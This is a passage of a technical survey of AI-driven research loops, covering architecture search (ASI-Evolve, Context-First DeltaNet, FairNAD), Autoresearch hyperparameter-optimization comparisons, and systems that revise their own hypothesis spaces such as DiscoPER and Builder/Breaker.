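*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) turns the ASI-Arch loop into a general framework. The user supplies a task, a store of background knowledge and an evaluation procedure, and can choose how the system selects parents. The system can rewrite a program completely or make small edits to it, which helps with large codebases. The paper reports the same 105 architectures and scores as the ASI-Arch paper, so its architecture results are not a second confirmation. *ASI-Evolve* gives 100 billion training tokens for the largest models, while the ASI-Arch paper gives 15 billion. The number of training steps and the batch size in the ASI-Arch paper imply roughly 15 billion.

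The range of tasks is new. In one, the system wrote rules for cleaning text before training. It scored the rules by a rating of 50 cleaned documents on a scale of 1 to 10, without training any models during the search. The researchers then trained 3-billion-parameter models on the cleaned text. Average accuracy on 18 benchmarks rose from 40.2% with the original data to 44.1%, compared with 42.4% for the best existing dataset they tested. The search thus improved benchmark accuracy by optimizing a proxy that takes much less compute to measure. In another task, 300 rounds of search modified a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, and the best variant raised the score on one mathematics competition from 67.5% to 80.0%.

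The paper also tests what human knowledge contributes, though only on packing 26 circles into a square, which takes little compute. Without the store of papers, the search started slowly but continued to improve. Prior knowledge may therefore mainly affect how soon the search can reach good designs. With the store, an archive that protected unusual candidates took 79 rounds to reach a top-level score, while a rule that favoured high scorers took 17. Diversity was less useful when the system already had good directions to follow. This may not hold for architectures, where each experiment takes hours of computing.

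### Context-First DeltaNet

*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) evaluated 63 candidates, each with about 150 million parameters, and trained the winner on over 13 billion tokens. Measured as parameters times tokens, the winner's training used roughly a hundred times as much compute as ASI-Arch used per candidate in its first stage.

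The team consisted of 16 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each briefed on a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or cache design. A scheduler chose which researcher would make the next proposal, balancing past success against the chance that a rarely chosen researcher would propose something useful. Two reviewers checked each proposal before another agent implemented it. Candidates could change how the memory stores, updates and returns information, but not the depth and width of the network or its feedforward layers. Each training step could take at most 1.2 times as long as it did for the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2 (GDN2).

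The objective combined three improvements over GDN2:

*U* = (1/3) × [(*L*<sub>0</sub> − *L*)/*s*<sub>*L*</sub> + (*Q* − *Q*<sub>0</sub>)/*s*<sub>*Q*</sub> + (*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>)/*s*<sub>*R*</sub>]

*L* is the language-modelling loss, *Q* is accuracy on common-sense questions and *R* is the ability to retrieve a fact hidden in a long text. The subscript 0 marks GDN2's scores, and each *s* is a fixed scale that makes the three comparable.

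The winner, Context-First DeltaNet (CFDN), adds a vector alongside GDN2's memory matrix. The vector contributes the same information to every lookup, while the matrix's contribution depends on the query. Together they predict the value to be stored. When the prediction is wrong, the vector updates first, and the matrix then updates to correct the remaining error. One agent introduced the vector, drawing on a published design, and another adjusted its correction using an idea from adaptive filtering. An intermediate version updated the matrix first, which improved language modelling but hurt the other two measures. An agent reversed the order because of this result, which would have been lost if the loop had discarded unsuccessful changes and their results.

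At 150 million parameters, CFDN lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 34.9 to 33.8 on WikiText and from 54.7 to 52.3 on LAMBADA. Common-sense accuracy fell from 43.6% to 43.3%, while synthetic retrieval rose from 25.8% to 29.8%. Liu and colleagues then trained the design from scratch at about 1.3 billion parameters, giving each architecture the same computing budget. The other two baselines in the comparison, GDN and KDA, are related human designs.

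| Design | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | Common-sense accuracy | Synthetic retrieval | Retrieval from real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 16.27 | 12.04 | 53.73% | 54.99% | 33.17% |
| KDA | 16.05 | 11.66 | 53.90% | 59.11% | 32.47% |
| GDN2 | 16.05 | 11.22 | 52.65% | 66.86% | 32.52% |
| CFDN | 15.74 | 11.04 | 54.53% | 67.29% | 33.41% |

Lower perplexity is better. CFDN had the best score in every column, and the search had not used the test of retrieval from real text. This is better evidence of transfer than ASI-Arch's, since the computing budgets matched. But CFDN's lead in synthetic retrieval had shrunk from 4 points to 0.4, and it came first on only two of the six real-text datasets. The settings list a single training seed, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between runs. The same group also ran the retest, and there had been almost no time for an independent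 one to appear.

The retrieval score used during the search was a particularly loose proxy. The test gave the model the first token of the answer, then supplied the correct earlier tokens as the model predicted each later one. CFDN scored 50.0% on this test and GDN2 scored 28.9%. The scales in the utility formula, worked out from the published scores, imply that this improvement accounted for about three quarters of CFDN's utility. Most of the lead disappeared when the models had to write the answers themselves. On one task with texts of about 4,000 tokens, CFDN scored 98% on the proxy but 1% on written answers, compared with 19% for GDN2's written answers.

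Liu and colleagues also changed the objective. A second search scored designs only on language modelling. Its best design reached a LAMBADA perplexity of 46.4, much better than CFDN's 52.3 at the same size, but did worse on WikiText, common sense and retrieval. Both searches used the same search space, so changing the score led the team to a different part of it.

Changes to the team also affected the results. CFDN had a utility of 1.04, whereas the best design had a utility of 0.54 when the agents had no specialist briefings, 0.56 when they kept no private notes between proposals, and 0.76 when they simply took turns. Each condition ran only once, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Every version of the team could express the same designs, which suggests that the results were limited partly by which designs the agents found.

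As with ASI-Arch, the result modifies a human design within a family that people chose. The novel part appears to be the update order, which is a more specific idea than another set of gates but not a new kind of network.

### Putting human design knowledge back in

Free-form code can express so many designs that the difficulty becomes deciding which to try. Sakuma and colleagues examined the ideas that an earlier open-ended system, NADER, had drawn from research papers. About 70% of the ideas for extracting features from images involved attention, which reflected what was popular in the literature more than the range of useful designs. Other ideas concerned training losses or three-dimensional data and had little to do with the task.

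To address this, experts defined the top two levels of a classification of ideas, such as whether an idea changes a single operation, a block or the whole network. A language model filled in the finer categories after reading the code of 14 well-known networks. The model then extracted 15,323 ideas from 1,149 papers and tagged them. The search method, FairNAD, samples evenly across categories instead of across individual ideas. With 55 equally likely categories, each has a 97% chance of being drawn at least once in 200 draws. If individual ideas were sampled evenly instead, a category that makes up one idea in a thousand would have an 18% chance.

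The researchers tested the method under NAS-Bench-201's training rules and size limits, but let the language model write any network code that fitted them. After 200 designs, CIFAR-100 accuracy depended heavily on where the ideas came from:

| Source and sampling of ideas | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language model's own ideas | 72.3% |
| Ideas from papers | 74.6% |
| Structured ideas from papers | 74.9% |
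| Structured ideas, each applied to a specified part of the network | 75.2% |
| The same, sampled evenly across categories | 77.1% |
| Full FairNAD method | 78.0% |

The best cell in the old fixed space scores 73.5%. The language model did not reach that score when it wrote free-form code using only its own ideas, although it could have written that cell. With ideas from papers, it exceeded 73.5%, which no search of the fixed space could have done. The structure also reduced the number of experiments needed, as FairNAD averaged 76.3% after 100 designs, about what NADER had reached after 500. Much of the open space was still useless in practice. Only 4% of the generated designs were valid without a step that shrank oversized networks, and adding that step raised the share to 56%.

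FairNAD's scores after 500 designs varied by about 1.3 points across three runs, much less than its lead of nearly five points over the fixed space. But the images are tiny and the networks have at most 1.5 million parameters, so these gains may not carry over to larger ones. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of free-form code, because the open search had a language model and a library of papers that most fixed-space methods lacked. A cleaner test would give one agent the same task twice, once with a fixed list of settings and once with the code itself. Researchers have done this with a small language-model training loop called Autoresearch.

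## Autoresearch: tuning fourteen settings against editing the code freely

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released Autoresearch as a small open-source project in early 2026. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent may not edit it. The second trains a small language model, and the agent can change anything in it, including the architecture, the optimizer and the batch size. The third holds a person's plain-language instructions to the agent. The agent works in the same keep-or-discard loop as in the molecular transformer study. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

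The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. A model that gives the correct next token a probability *p* needs −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits to encode it, so better predictions mean a lower score. Counting per byte keeps scores comparable if the agent changes how the text splits into tokens. Because training time is fixed, a slower design trains on less data, and the best design depends partly on the GPU.

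*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists later work that extends this kind of loop to other problems, including the later stages of language-model training and the discovery of adversarial attacks. In his announcement, quoted in Garry's List's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, Karpathy modestly described what the agent finds as "better settings" for the architecture, the optimizer and the hyperparameters, which are numbers such as the learning rate that people normally fix before training. If the gains come mostly from settings, older programs built to tune settings should do about as well.

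### Nine ways to search

In March 2026, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues compared nine search methods in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* Eight searched a fixed list of 14 settings, and one edited the training script itself. A program built the list by collecting every constant in the script that had a name in capitals and a literal value. The 14 settings cover the network's depth, width, attention-head size and attention pattern, two batch sizes, four learning rates, weight decay, and three numbers that control how the learning rate changes during training. The researchers chose the ranges by hand, allowing between 4 and 24 layers, for example, where Karpathy's default was 8. Automatic extraction kept their own preferences out of the list, but the list still reflected Karpathy's decisions about which numbers to write as constants.

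Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, enough for 288 full five-minute trials, and ran three times with different random seeds. The time language models spent writing proposals did not count toward this limit. The main language model was Qwen3.5-27B, which has open weights and 27 billion parameters.

| Method | What it could change | Best score (mean) | Spread across seeds | Out-of-memory trials |
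|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's default | – | about 0.991 | – | – |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| SMAC | 14 settings | 0.9778 | 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| LLAMBO, original method | 14 settings | 0.9862 | 0.0041 | 48% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 14 settings | 0.9882 | 0.0012 | 61% |
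| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |
| Agent, Qwen3.5-27B | all the code | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | all the code | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| Centaur, Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9763 | 0.0005 | 15% |
| Centaur, Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |

Lower scores are better, and the spread is a standard deviation. Each score is the best of several hundred trials on the same validation text, which makes every method look slightly better than it is. The largest improvement over the default is only 1.7%.

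### TPE, CMA-ES and the hybrid

TPE, the tree-structured Parzen estimator, divides past trials into a good group and the rest. It estimates how common each value of a setting is in the two groups and tries values that are much more common among the good trials. If learning rates near 0.02 make up 30% of the good trials but 5% of the others, the ratio is 6, and TPE will propose more rates near 0.02. SMAC also chooses settings to try, but it does so by predicting scores with a collection of decision trees.

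CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws its candidates from a bell-shaped cloud over the space of settings:

*x* ~ *N*(μ, σ<sup>2</sup>*C*)

Here μ is the centre of the cloud, σ its overall size and *C* its shape. As results come in, the centre moves towards the better candidates and the cloud stretches in the directions that helped. If deep networks do well only with low learning rates, *C* changes to reflect this, and CMA-ES proposes deep networks and low learning rates together.

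These methods also learned which settings would exhaust the GPU's memory, because a failed trial counted as a score of 100. LLAMBO instead uses a language model to predict which untried settings will do well. The original version included every earlier failure in the model's input, but LLAMBO's trials still ran out of memory almost as often as those of random search. Ferreira and colleagues take this as a sign that small and mid-sized language models keep poor track of a search.

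Their hybrid, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes a configuration on every trial. On about 30% of trials, the language model receives that proposal along with μ, σ, *C*, the five best configurations and the last 20 trials, and can replace the proposal with its own. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen model replaced it every time. CMA-ES learns from the result whichever of the two made the proposal. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed long-range attention in every layer and a batch size of 61. The language model changed these to short-range attention and a batch size of 64, and the trial set a new best for that run. Both changes were in line with common knowledge about saving memory and the batch sizes that suit GPUs.

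Centaur's most visible benefit with Qwen was consistency. Its spread across seeds was 0.0005, compared with 0.0036 for CMA-ES alone, while its mean was only 0.0005 better than TPE's. Ferreira and colleagues also point out that the language model produced a quarter of the new best results in one run. But it made 32% of the trials in that run, so its proposals set new bests slightly less often than CMA-ES's did.

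It is also unclear how much Centaur gains from a stronger language model. It had the best score in the table with Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). But with a Qwen model of only 0.8 billion parameters, given 10% of the trials, it averaged 0.9744 over two runs, within the spread of the Opus result. Raising the larger Qwen model's share of the trials to 80% worsened the score to 0.9902, behind random search.

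### What the freedom to edit code was worth

Qwen3.5-27B improved on the default by less than 0.001 when it could change only the 14 settings, and by almost 0.01 when it could edit the code. So the freedom to edit code helped this model, although the code-editing agent also saw the whole training script and could write answers eight times as long.

TPE reached 0.9768 in the same fixed space, so the space did not prevent the restricted agent from finding better configurations. The agent explored little of that space, and its choices for each setting had a standard deviation of about 3.5% of the permitted range, compared with about 20% for TPE.

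The code-editing agent could also write any values it liked for the same 14 constants, so every configuration that TPE or Centaur found was available to it. With Opus 4.6 it averaged 0.9770. Ferreira and colleagues say this falls short of TPE, but the gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the smaller spread, and three runs of each method are too few to show which is better. Centaur with Opus beat TPE by 0.0029, more than either spread. That difference is better supported, though it also rests on three runs.

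There is no result for Opus 4.6 proposing values for the 14 settings by itself, so we can't tell whether it needed the freedom to edit code or was simply better than Qwen at choosing settings. Weaker models could not use that freedom. The 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen ended at 0.9910 when it edited code, no better than the default, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote code that failed in 87% to 94% of trials.

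The experiment may also understate what free editing can do. Five-minute runs favour changes that help immediately, and an unfamiliar mechanism may need longer training or several rounds of debugging. The code-editing agent had instructions to prefer a small gain from deleting code to a large gain from added complexity, which discourages additions that a list of settings doesn't cover. The agents also could not look up papers or documentation, although ideas from papers made a large difference in the FairNAD image-network experiments.

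### Prior knowledge against search

The restricted agent stayed close to where it started, and language models do the same on other problems. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) gave three open-weight models 50 attempts to minimize functions, showing them only the score of each attempt. On 100 two-dimensional functions with many local minima, where almost any downhill route leads somewhere good, the models beat CMA-ES on an average of 82. They beat it on only 40 of 100 problems based on physical systems, where the good solutions were isolated, and on 13 of 48 standard test functions in five dimensions. When the researchers supplied ten random points and asked for the next guess, the guess was always closer to the best point so far than to the latest one.

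Redko and colleagues explain this by what each method can update. A classical optimizer adjusts its parameters θ after every result:

θ<sub>*k*+1</sub> = *U*(θ<sub>*k*</sub>, *x*<sub>*k*+1</sub>, *y*<sub>*k*+1</sub>)

In this rule, *x* is the candidate, *y* is its result and *U* is the optimizer's update procedure. A language model's weights stay frozen during the search, and new results only lengthen its input. On this account, feedback can change the model's input but not how the model interprets it. But language models can learn a good deal from their input, so the account is more an interpretation of the results than something the experiments establish.

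The same group then had language models write GPU kernels, which are short programs for operations such as matrix multiplication. They compared CUDA, a widely used language, with TVM IR, which is rarer in public code. Over five rounds of feedback on the harder tasks with small inputs, the share of correct kernels from OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b rose from 33% to 44% in CUDA but fell from 65% to 35% in TVM IR. MetaSchedule, a classical search program for TVM, performed about as well as the language models at the benchmark's usual input sizes, but at unusually small sizes it produced the faster kernel in 65% to 71% of cases.

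In a further test, Redko and colleagues held the kernel code fixed and let each method choose only its numerical parameters. TPE tried a much wider range of values than the language models and found faster kernels, just as it had found better training settings in the Autoresearch experiment.

If prior knowledge matters this much, Autoresearch is a favourable place to let an agent edit code, since public repositories contain many Python scripts for training small transformers. Editing code freely might help less on an unfamiliar problem. The kernel results are only moderate evidence for this, because the CUDA and TVM tasks began from different reference programs and the models' exact training data is not public.

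### Do agents search architectures or tune settings?

An agent that can change an architecture might still spend its time adjusting numerical settings. Li examined this with the 10,469 dashcam experiments and concluded that the agents did real architecture search. The main evidence comes from 838 experiments, which Li grouped by their combination of feature extractor and encoder. Differences between groups accounted for 94% of the variance in scores, leaving 6% for the other settings.

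That figure depends heavily on which experiments are in the sample. With ten experiments from each group, it dropped to 50%. Among experiments that used V-JEPA 2, a feature extractor trained on video, the choice of encoder explained only 3.5% of the variance. Most of the effect therefore came from choosing V-JEPA 2 over an extractor trained on still images.

More importantly, the share of variance measures how much the options differ, not how the agents spent their effort. Suppose an agent runs 50 trials with a poor extractor, switches once to a good one and runs 50 more, changing only learning rates within each half. The extractor would still explain nearly all the variance, although the agent made one architectural decision and 98 adjustments to settings. Li's check on a second collision dataset found that architecture explained 75% of the variance, but it can't show how agents behave either,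 because its 31 configurations were randomly sampled.

Li also compared the agents with random search. After 50 experiments, the agents' best average precision, a measure of how well a model separates collisions from other clips, was 0.985, against 0.965 for random search. After 100 experiments, the gap had halved. However, the count began only after people had fixed the last major bug. By then the agents had thousands of earlier results and had moved towards V-JEPA 2, while random search started from nothing.

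For much of the campaign, some settings in the agents' configuration files had no effect. The training program ignored their choice of loss function and always used the same method of pooling features. People found these bugs, and over the three days in which they fixed them and two evaluation errors, the best recorded score rose from 0.848 to 0.925. Unlike an agent that edits the training script, an agent that only chooses settings cannot read the code that runs.

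The agents left the initial design space once, when they proposed joining the outputs of three feature extractors. They tried more than 50 variants of this idea, and the best came tenth overall, with a score of 0.901. The winning design combined options already in the initial space.

### Newer models and other objectives

*Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a rerun with models released since mid-2026, but it also changes the objective. It uses Karpathy's training setup and replaces the single score with nine separate targets, such as the fewest parameters or the shortest training time. To qualify, a design must keep its validation bits per byte below 1.05, a limit slightly looser than the starting program's score, and stay within limits on other resources. The qualifying design with the lowest value of the target wins. Six kinds of language-model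 search ran with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, while TPE again searched within a preset list of settings. Each search had 100 experiments of up to ten minutes.

TPE came last of the seven methods in the Opus 5 comparison. The simplest agent, Sequential Search, changes one program at a time and keeps improvements, much as Autoresearch does. It ranked second with both language models.

| Target (lower is better) | Starting program | TPE, preset settings | Sequential Search, Opus 5 |
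|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 15.2 |
| Tokens needed to reach the quality threshold (millions) | 399 | 388 | 152 |
| Training time to reach the threshold (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 |
| Peak training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.57 |
| Memory per active request (KiB) | 33,790 | 17,790 | 1 |
| Time to generate text (milliseconds) | 465 | 231 | 99 |

Some of these gains required designs that no combination of the preset settings could produce. For example, to reduce the number of parameters, agents reused one block of the network several times with the same weights and learned how strongly each pass should affect the result. Validation loss alone gives little reward for such a design, since its main advantage is its small size. As with compound D in the drug example, the larger space helped when the objective rewarded the strengths of the options it added.

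The results don't overturn those of Ferreira and colleagues, because none of the nine targets is the lowest possible bits per byte. Only TPE used the preset list, so the comparison changes the search method along with the search space. TPE also had about a third as many trials as in the earlier study. Each design was trained with a single random seed, so smaller differences between the agents could be noise, though the largest gaps are far too wide for seeds to explain.

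Chen and colleagues also checked whether the discoveries still help when training runs longer. They gave the discoveries to a new search aimed at model quality and trained the resulting design for an hour. It scored 0.9112 bits per byte on held-out text, compared with 0.9295 for the starting program at essentially the same size. This supports the suspicion that Autoresearch misses useful ideas by judging five-minute runs on a single score. However, tuning the starting program's settings might have produced some of the same improvement.

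*Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) builds on the idea behind Centaur. It puts a language-model agent called Sara in charge of a Bayesian optimizer, a program that predicts the score of an untried setting and how uncertain that prediction is. Centaur's language model could only replace a proposal, whereas Sara can also narrow the permitted ranges, change the rule for choosing the next trial, or turn an objective into a constraint partway through a run. Brunzema and colleagues report that Sara performed substantially better than Centaur in their own experiments. Sara can therefore revise the optimizer's objective, but in the tests of this ability it did so in response to changes in requirements that it had not initiated.

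## Systems that add to their own hypothesis space

The Autoresearch agents could rewrite a training script, but they worked with concepts people had already invented. Cao and Yang argued in July 2026 that this is true of current AI systems in general. A benchmark comes with a task, a permitted form of answer and a standard of success, and a theorem prover comes with a formal language and a checker. A system can search well inside such a frame without finding out whether the frame is adequate. When a system searches for theories or models of data, the frame includes its hypothesis space, which is the set of theories or models it can propose. Several 2026 projects try to let a system enlarge that space itself.

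One of the two obstacles Cao and Yang see is the vocabulary gap, the difficulty of inventing new basic concepts and keeping them for later use. They imagine a model that has never been exposed to mathematics and is shown five apples, seven chairs and three people. They say no current system would form a concept of number in this situation and reuse it elsewhere.

The verifier gap, the difficulty of judging a new concept's worth, takes two forms. Sometimes the standard is clear but slow to apply, as when a drug candidate needs years of trials. In the harder case, nobody can yet describe the tasks that would justify the concept, because describing them requires the concept itself. An evaluator built for the old tasks will then fail to measure much of the concept's value.

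### When a new concept is worth adding

The first of Cao and Yang's two conditions, that a concept must save more than its own definition costs, can be written as:

*D* + Σ*L*′(*f*) < Σ*L*(*f*)

Here *L*(*f*) and *L*′(*f*) are the lengths of the shortest solution to task *f* that the system can find within its budget, before and after it gains the concept. *D* is the length of the concept's definition. Suppose ten tasks each need a 100-bit solution, or 1,000 bits in total. A concept that takes 50 bits to define and cuts each solution to 60 bits reduces the total to 50 + 600 = 650 bits. For one task, the same concept would raise the total from 100 bits to 110. The condition therefore has to hold across a family of tasks, since almost any new label can shorten the description of a single case.

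The second condition requires the concept to bring some unsolved task within budget. This conflicts with the first condition if both apply to the same family of tasks, because an unsolved task counts as infinitely long, which makes the old total infinite. Any concept with a finite definition then passes the first condition if it leaves no task unsolved, even if it makes every other solution longer. If even one task remains unsolved, the new total is also infinite and the concept fails, however useful it is. The conditions make more sense if the first covers only the tasks the system could already solve.

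DreamCoder, a system that learns to write programs, adds concepts in a limited setting. It solves a set of tasks, finds fragments that recur in the solutions and turns them into named functions in a library. Later programs can call these functions, which makes them shorter and easier to find. But the tasks come from a fixed distribution and people supply the test of success, so DreamCoder avoids the harder form of the verifier gap. Its new functions are also combinations of old ones, so they help it find more programs without expanding the set of programs it can express.

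DreamCoder is on the third level of Cao and Yang's four-level ladder of "innovation autonomy". No current system clearly reaches the fourth, where a system would invent concepts and revise its own standards. Cao and Yang acknowledge that the framework is mostly conceptual and still needs controlled experiments. One test they suggest is to remove a concept and see whether performance drops. They prefer this to relying on an observer's impression that something new has appeared, partly because of what happened with AM and Eurisko.

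### Revising a theory by experiment

In *Learning to Outgrow a Theory*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on a system that enlarges its hypothesis space when the evidence requires it. The system can run experiments on simulated environments whose state changes over time according to a hidden law. It starts with a model class, a set of equations that share a form but differ in their parameter values.

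Discovery programs often choose experiments on which their candidate theories disagree. This strategy fails if all the candidates omit the same mechanism. Suppose the true response levels off at high inputs but every candidate is a straight line. At low inputs, the lines fit well and agree with one another, so nothing suggests that all of them are wrong.

Choosing experiments for the information they give about a parameter can fail in a similar way. In an example from the paper, every hypothesis in the current class says that the average result of one experiment is an unknown number θ and that the average result of a second is zero, but the second average is not actually zero. A program that always picks the experiment expected to reveal most about θ will run the first one forever. Its estimate of θ will grow more precise, but it will never collect the data that would reveal the error.

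Ma and colleagues' system instead pairs each proposed change to the equations, called a structural edit, with an experiment that would show whether the edit is needed. It calculates what the edited model predicts and how badly the current model class would fit those predictions, even with the best parameter values. A single set of values has to fit all the experiments together. Suppose the current class predicts the same average in two experiments, while the true averages differ by two standard deviations of the noise. Adjusting the parameter is enough to fit either experiment alone, but no single value fits both. If a share *w* of the observations comes from the first experiment, the expected evidence against the class per observation is 2*w*(1 − *w*). This is zero if all the observations come from one experiment and peaks at 0.5 when they are split equally.

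The system tests a promising edit before changing the theory. It commits to a rival prediction, then runs the experiment and divides the probability of the result under the rival by its probability under the current class. It multiplies these ratios as results come in. If the first four ratios are 2, 3, 0.9 and 4, the running product is 2, 6, 5.4 and then 21.6. With a threshold of 20, the system rejects the current class after the fourth result.

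A threshold of 20 corresponds to an error rate of 5%. If the current class is correct, the ratios behave like fair bets, and a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. This limit holds even though the system checks the total after every result and uses it to choose the next experiment. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every result would not keep the error rate at 5%.

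The actual procedure is stricter than the example. It uses the parameter values that make the current class best fit all the results since the last revision, which can only lower the product. It also divides the 5% error rate among successive revisions, allowing 0.05/[*j*(*j* + 1)] for the *j*th model class. The thresholds for the first three classes are therefore 40, 120 and 240, so a product of 21.6 would not reject even the first.

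Ma and colleagues trained the system on 2,000 simulated environments with known mechanisms, then tested it on 400 others, with up to 32 experiments in each. It recovered the exact mechanism in 89.5% of the test environments. A version that used the same rejection test but chose edits and experiments separately did so in 79.5%. A third method, which started with a large fixed library of operators, did so in 77.0%, and it had to fit 422 candidate models per environment, compared with 68 for the version with separate choices and 46 for the original system.

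These figures suggest that adding structure only when needed mainly saved computation. Without training on which experiments suit which edits, the joint method recovered 78.8%, just 2.5 points more than the large fixed library. That training improved recovery more than letting the hypothesis space grow did.

The shared parameters mattered too. When the score allowed a separate refit for each experiment, recovery fell to 70.5%.

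The advantage held up when the test environments differed from those used in training:

| Test condition | Edits and experiments chosen separately | Chosen together |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar combinations of mechanisms | 82.5% | 90.5% |
| New combinations | 72.0% | 84.0% |
| A mechanism withheld from training | 68.0% | 79.2% |
| Parameters outside the training range | 68.0% | 80.5% |
| Different experiment costs | 69.5% | 82.0% |

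The withheld mechanism was still on the system's list of permitted edits, so the system had to recognize when to use an edit it had never practised with, which is easier than inventing one.

The method also did better on problems that Ma and colleagues had not generated. On two public collections of differential equations, it found the right revision for 69.8% and 73.3% of systems, compared with 57.1% and 60.0% when it chose edits and experiments separately. On DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark of 11 simulated worlds, it succeeded in 42 of 55 trials, compared with 34 for the baseline, but five of the eight extra successes came from a single world.

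### When the right edit is missing

People supplied the list of edits, which the paper calls a grammar. It includes powers and products of variables, responses that level off, outside forces, time delays, one hidden variable and changes in how the state is measured. The system can combine up to three of these. It can therefore move beyond its initial model class, but only to models that the grammar allowed from the start.

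Ma and colleagues tested the system in 200 environments with mechanisms that its grammar could not express. One was hysteresis, in which behaviour depends on how the present state was reached. The system correctly reported that its library was insufficient in 88% of cases and accepted a false model in 5.5%. When edits and experiments were chosen separately, the figures were 70% and 14%.

Such a warning is useful because an ordinary search returns its best candidate even when none is adequate. The people running an outer loop could use it to decide when to extend the search space, which they can't judge from a stalled score alone. But someone still has to work out that hysteresis is missing and add it, because the system cannot construct an unrestricted new representation, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. The 88% figure also covers only cases in which the library was too small, so it doesn't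 show how often the system would give the same warning after overlooking an edit that would have worked.

A drawback of extending the grammar is that a larger hypothesis space can contain several theories that no available experiment can distinguish. On tasks with one identifiable answer, the system recovered the exact formula 91% of the time. That rate fell to 52% when two formulas made equivalent predictions and to 34% when more than two did, although the system still found one of the equivalent formulas at least 94% of the time.

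### Hypotheses written as code

A system can avoid a fixed grammar by writing its hypotheses as programs. *Autonomous Scientific Discovery via Iterative Meta-Reflection* (Zhao, Beery and Mac Aodha, 2026) describes DiscoPER, which explores a dataset without being told what to look for. Each hypothesis is a statement with a Python program that tests it, and the program can perform almost any statistical analysis. Standard methods for finding causal structure look only for direct links between pairs of variables, so ten variables give at most 90 one-way links.

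In each round of DiscoPER, a language model receives a summary of the data and proposes a hypothesis. The system can adjust the test on one part of the data but can run it only once on a held-out part. It accepts the hypothesis if the effect size is at least 0.2 and the *p*-value is at most 0.05 on both parts, and the effect on the held-out part is at least 60% as large as on the first. Every five rounds, another language model reads all the accepted and rejected hypotheses. It looks for neglected variables, factors that might explain several findings at once, and results worth combining. Its notes guide the next proposals.

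The researchers tested DiscoPER on wildlife records from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post photographs of plants, animals and fungi, to see whether it could find patterns ecologists already knew, such as the northward movement of monarch butterflies in spring and summer. With 800 records it found eight of nine known patterns, or seven without the reflection step. With 50,000 records it found eight of twelve, or six without reflection. Two language-model systems given partial guidance found at most three patterns in either dataset.

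Although DiscoPER could express almost any test, it mostly proposed simple ones. Without reflection, 92% of its hypotheses were that one group had a higher value than another. Reflection reduced this to 69%. In one run, DiscoPER had compared fungi and plants by latitude and longitude separately, and the reflection step suggested testing the two together. The data supported the resulting hypothesis, which the version without reflection never proposed.

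DiscoPER can also ask a vision model to describe the photographs, which could in principle add variables that the original table lacks. But in the two examples that Zhao and colleagues present in detail, DiscoPER used the descriptions only as ideas for what to test. One description contrasted fungi on shaded forest floors with dandelions on open ground, but the test that followed compared their latitudes, which were already in the table.

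A language model might appear to discover well-known ecological patterns when it is only recalling them. To check for this, Zhao and colleagues reversed five relationships in the data, for example by moving 70% of the fungus records to spring. The model still proposed many hypotheses from prior knowledge, but the evaluation step rejected those that the altered data did not support, and the accepted findings matched the altered data. This is good evidence that the evaluation step works, but weaker evidence about whether the model can propose hypotheses that ecologists have not already thought of.

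DiscoPER's rule for accepting hypotheses never changed, and it tests for statistical support, not importance. About 73% of its proposals passed on the smaller dataset, but Zhao and colleagues point out that a system could raise this rate by proposing obvious hypotheses. In longer runs the rate fell while the number of known patterns found kept rising, so a loop that maximized the rate would have favoured the easy early proposals. Counting known patterns is a better measure, but it works only because ecologists had already decided which patterns mattered. This is an example of the verifier gap, since no such list exists for a new kind of finding.

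### When does search become discovery?

*Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science* (Wang and Buehler, 2026) proposes a formal way to tell when a system has left its old hypothesis space. It describes a research system by the types of object it can handle, such as protein structures and equations, and the operations that turn one type into another. Retrieval adds another object of an existing type. Search finds a new combination of existing types and operations. Discovery changes the types, operations, tools or tests, while keeping a record of how the old evidence fits into the new scheme.

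The two researchers, both at MIT, state these definitions in category theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with objects and the mappings between them. One consequence is that if no chain of operations leads from the old types to a new type, the system can't produce an example of the new type by reinterpreting old evidence and has to get new evidence.

Their main example is Builder/Breaker, which looks for a formula that predicts which parts of a protein are most flexible. It treats the protein as a network of springs. The Breaker chooses proteins likely to expose weaknesses in the current formula, and the Builder proposes changes to it. An automatic check then refits both versions to the same data and accepts a change only if it reduces

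*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*)

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the formula *M*, and the second is the number needed to describe what the formula leaves unexplained in the data *D*. As in Cao and Yang's first condition, a change that adds complexity must improve the fit enough to offset it. Only 25 of 388 proposed changes passed, and some of those removed features.

The final formula was

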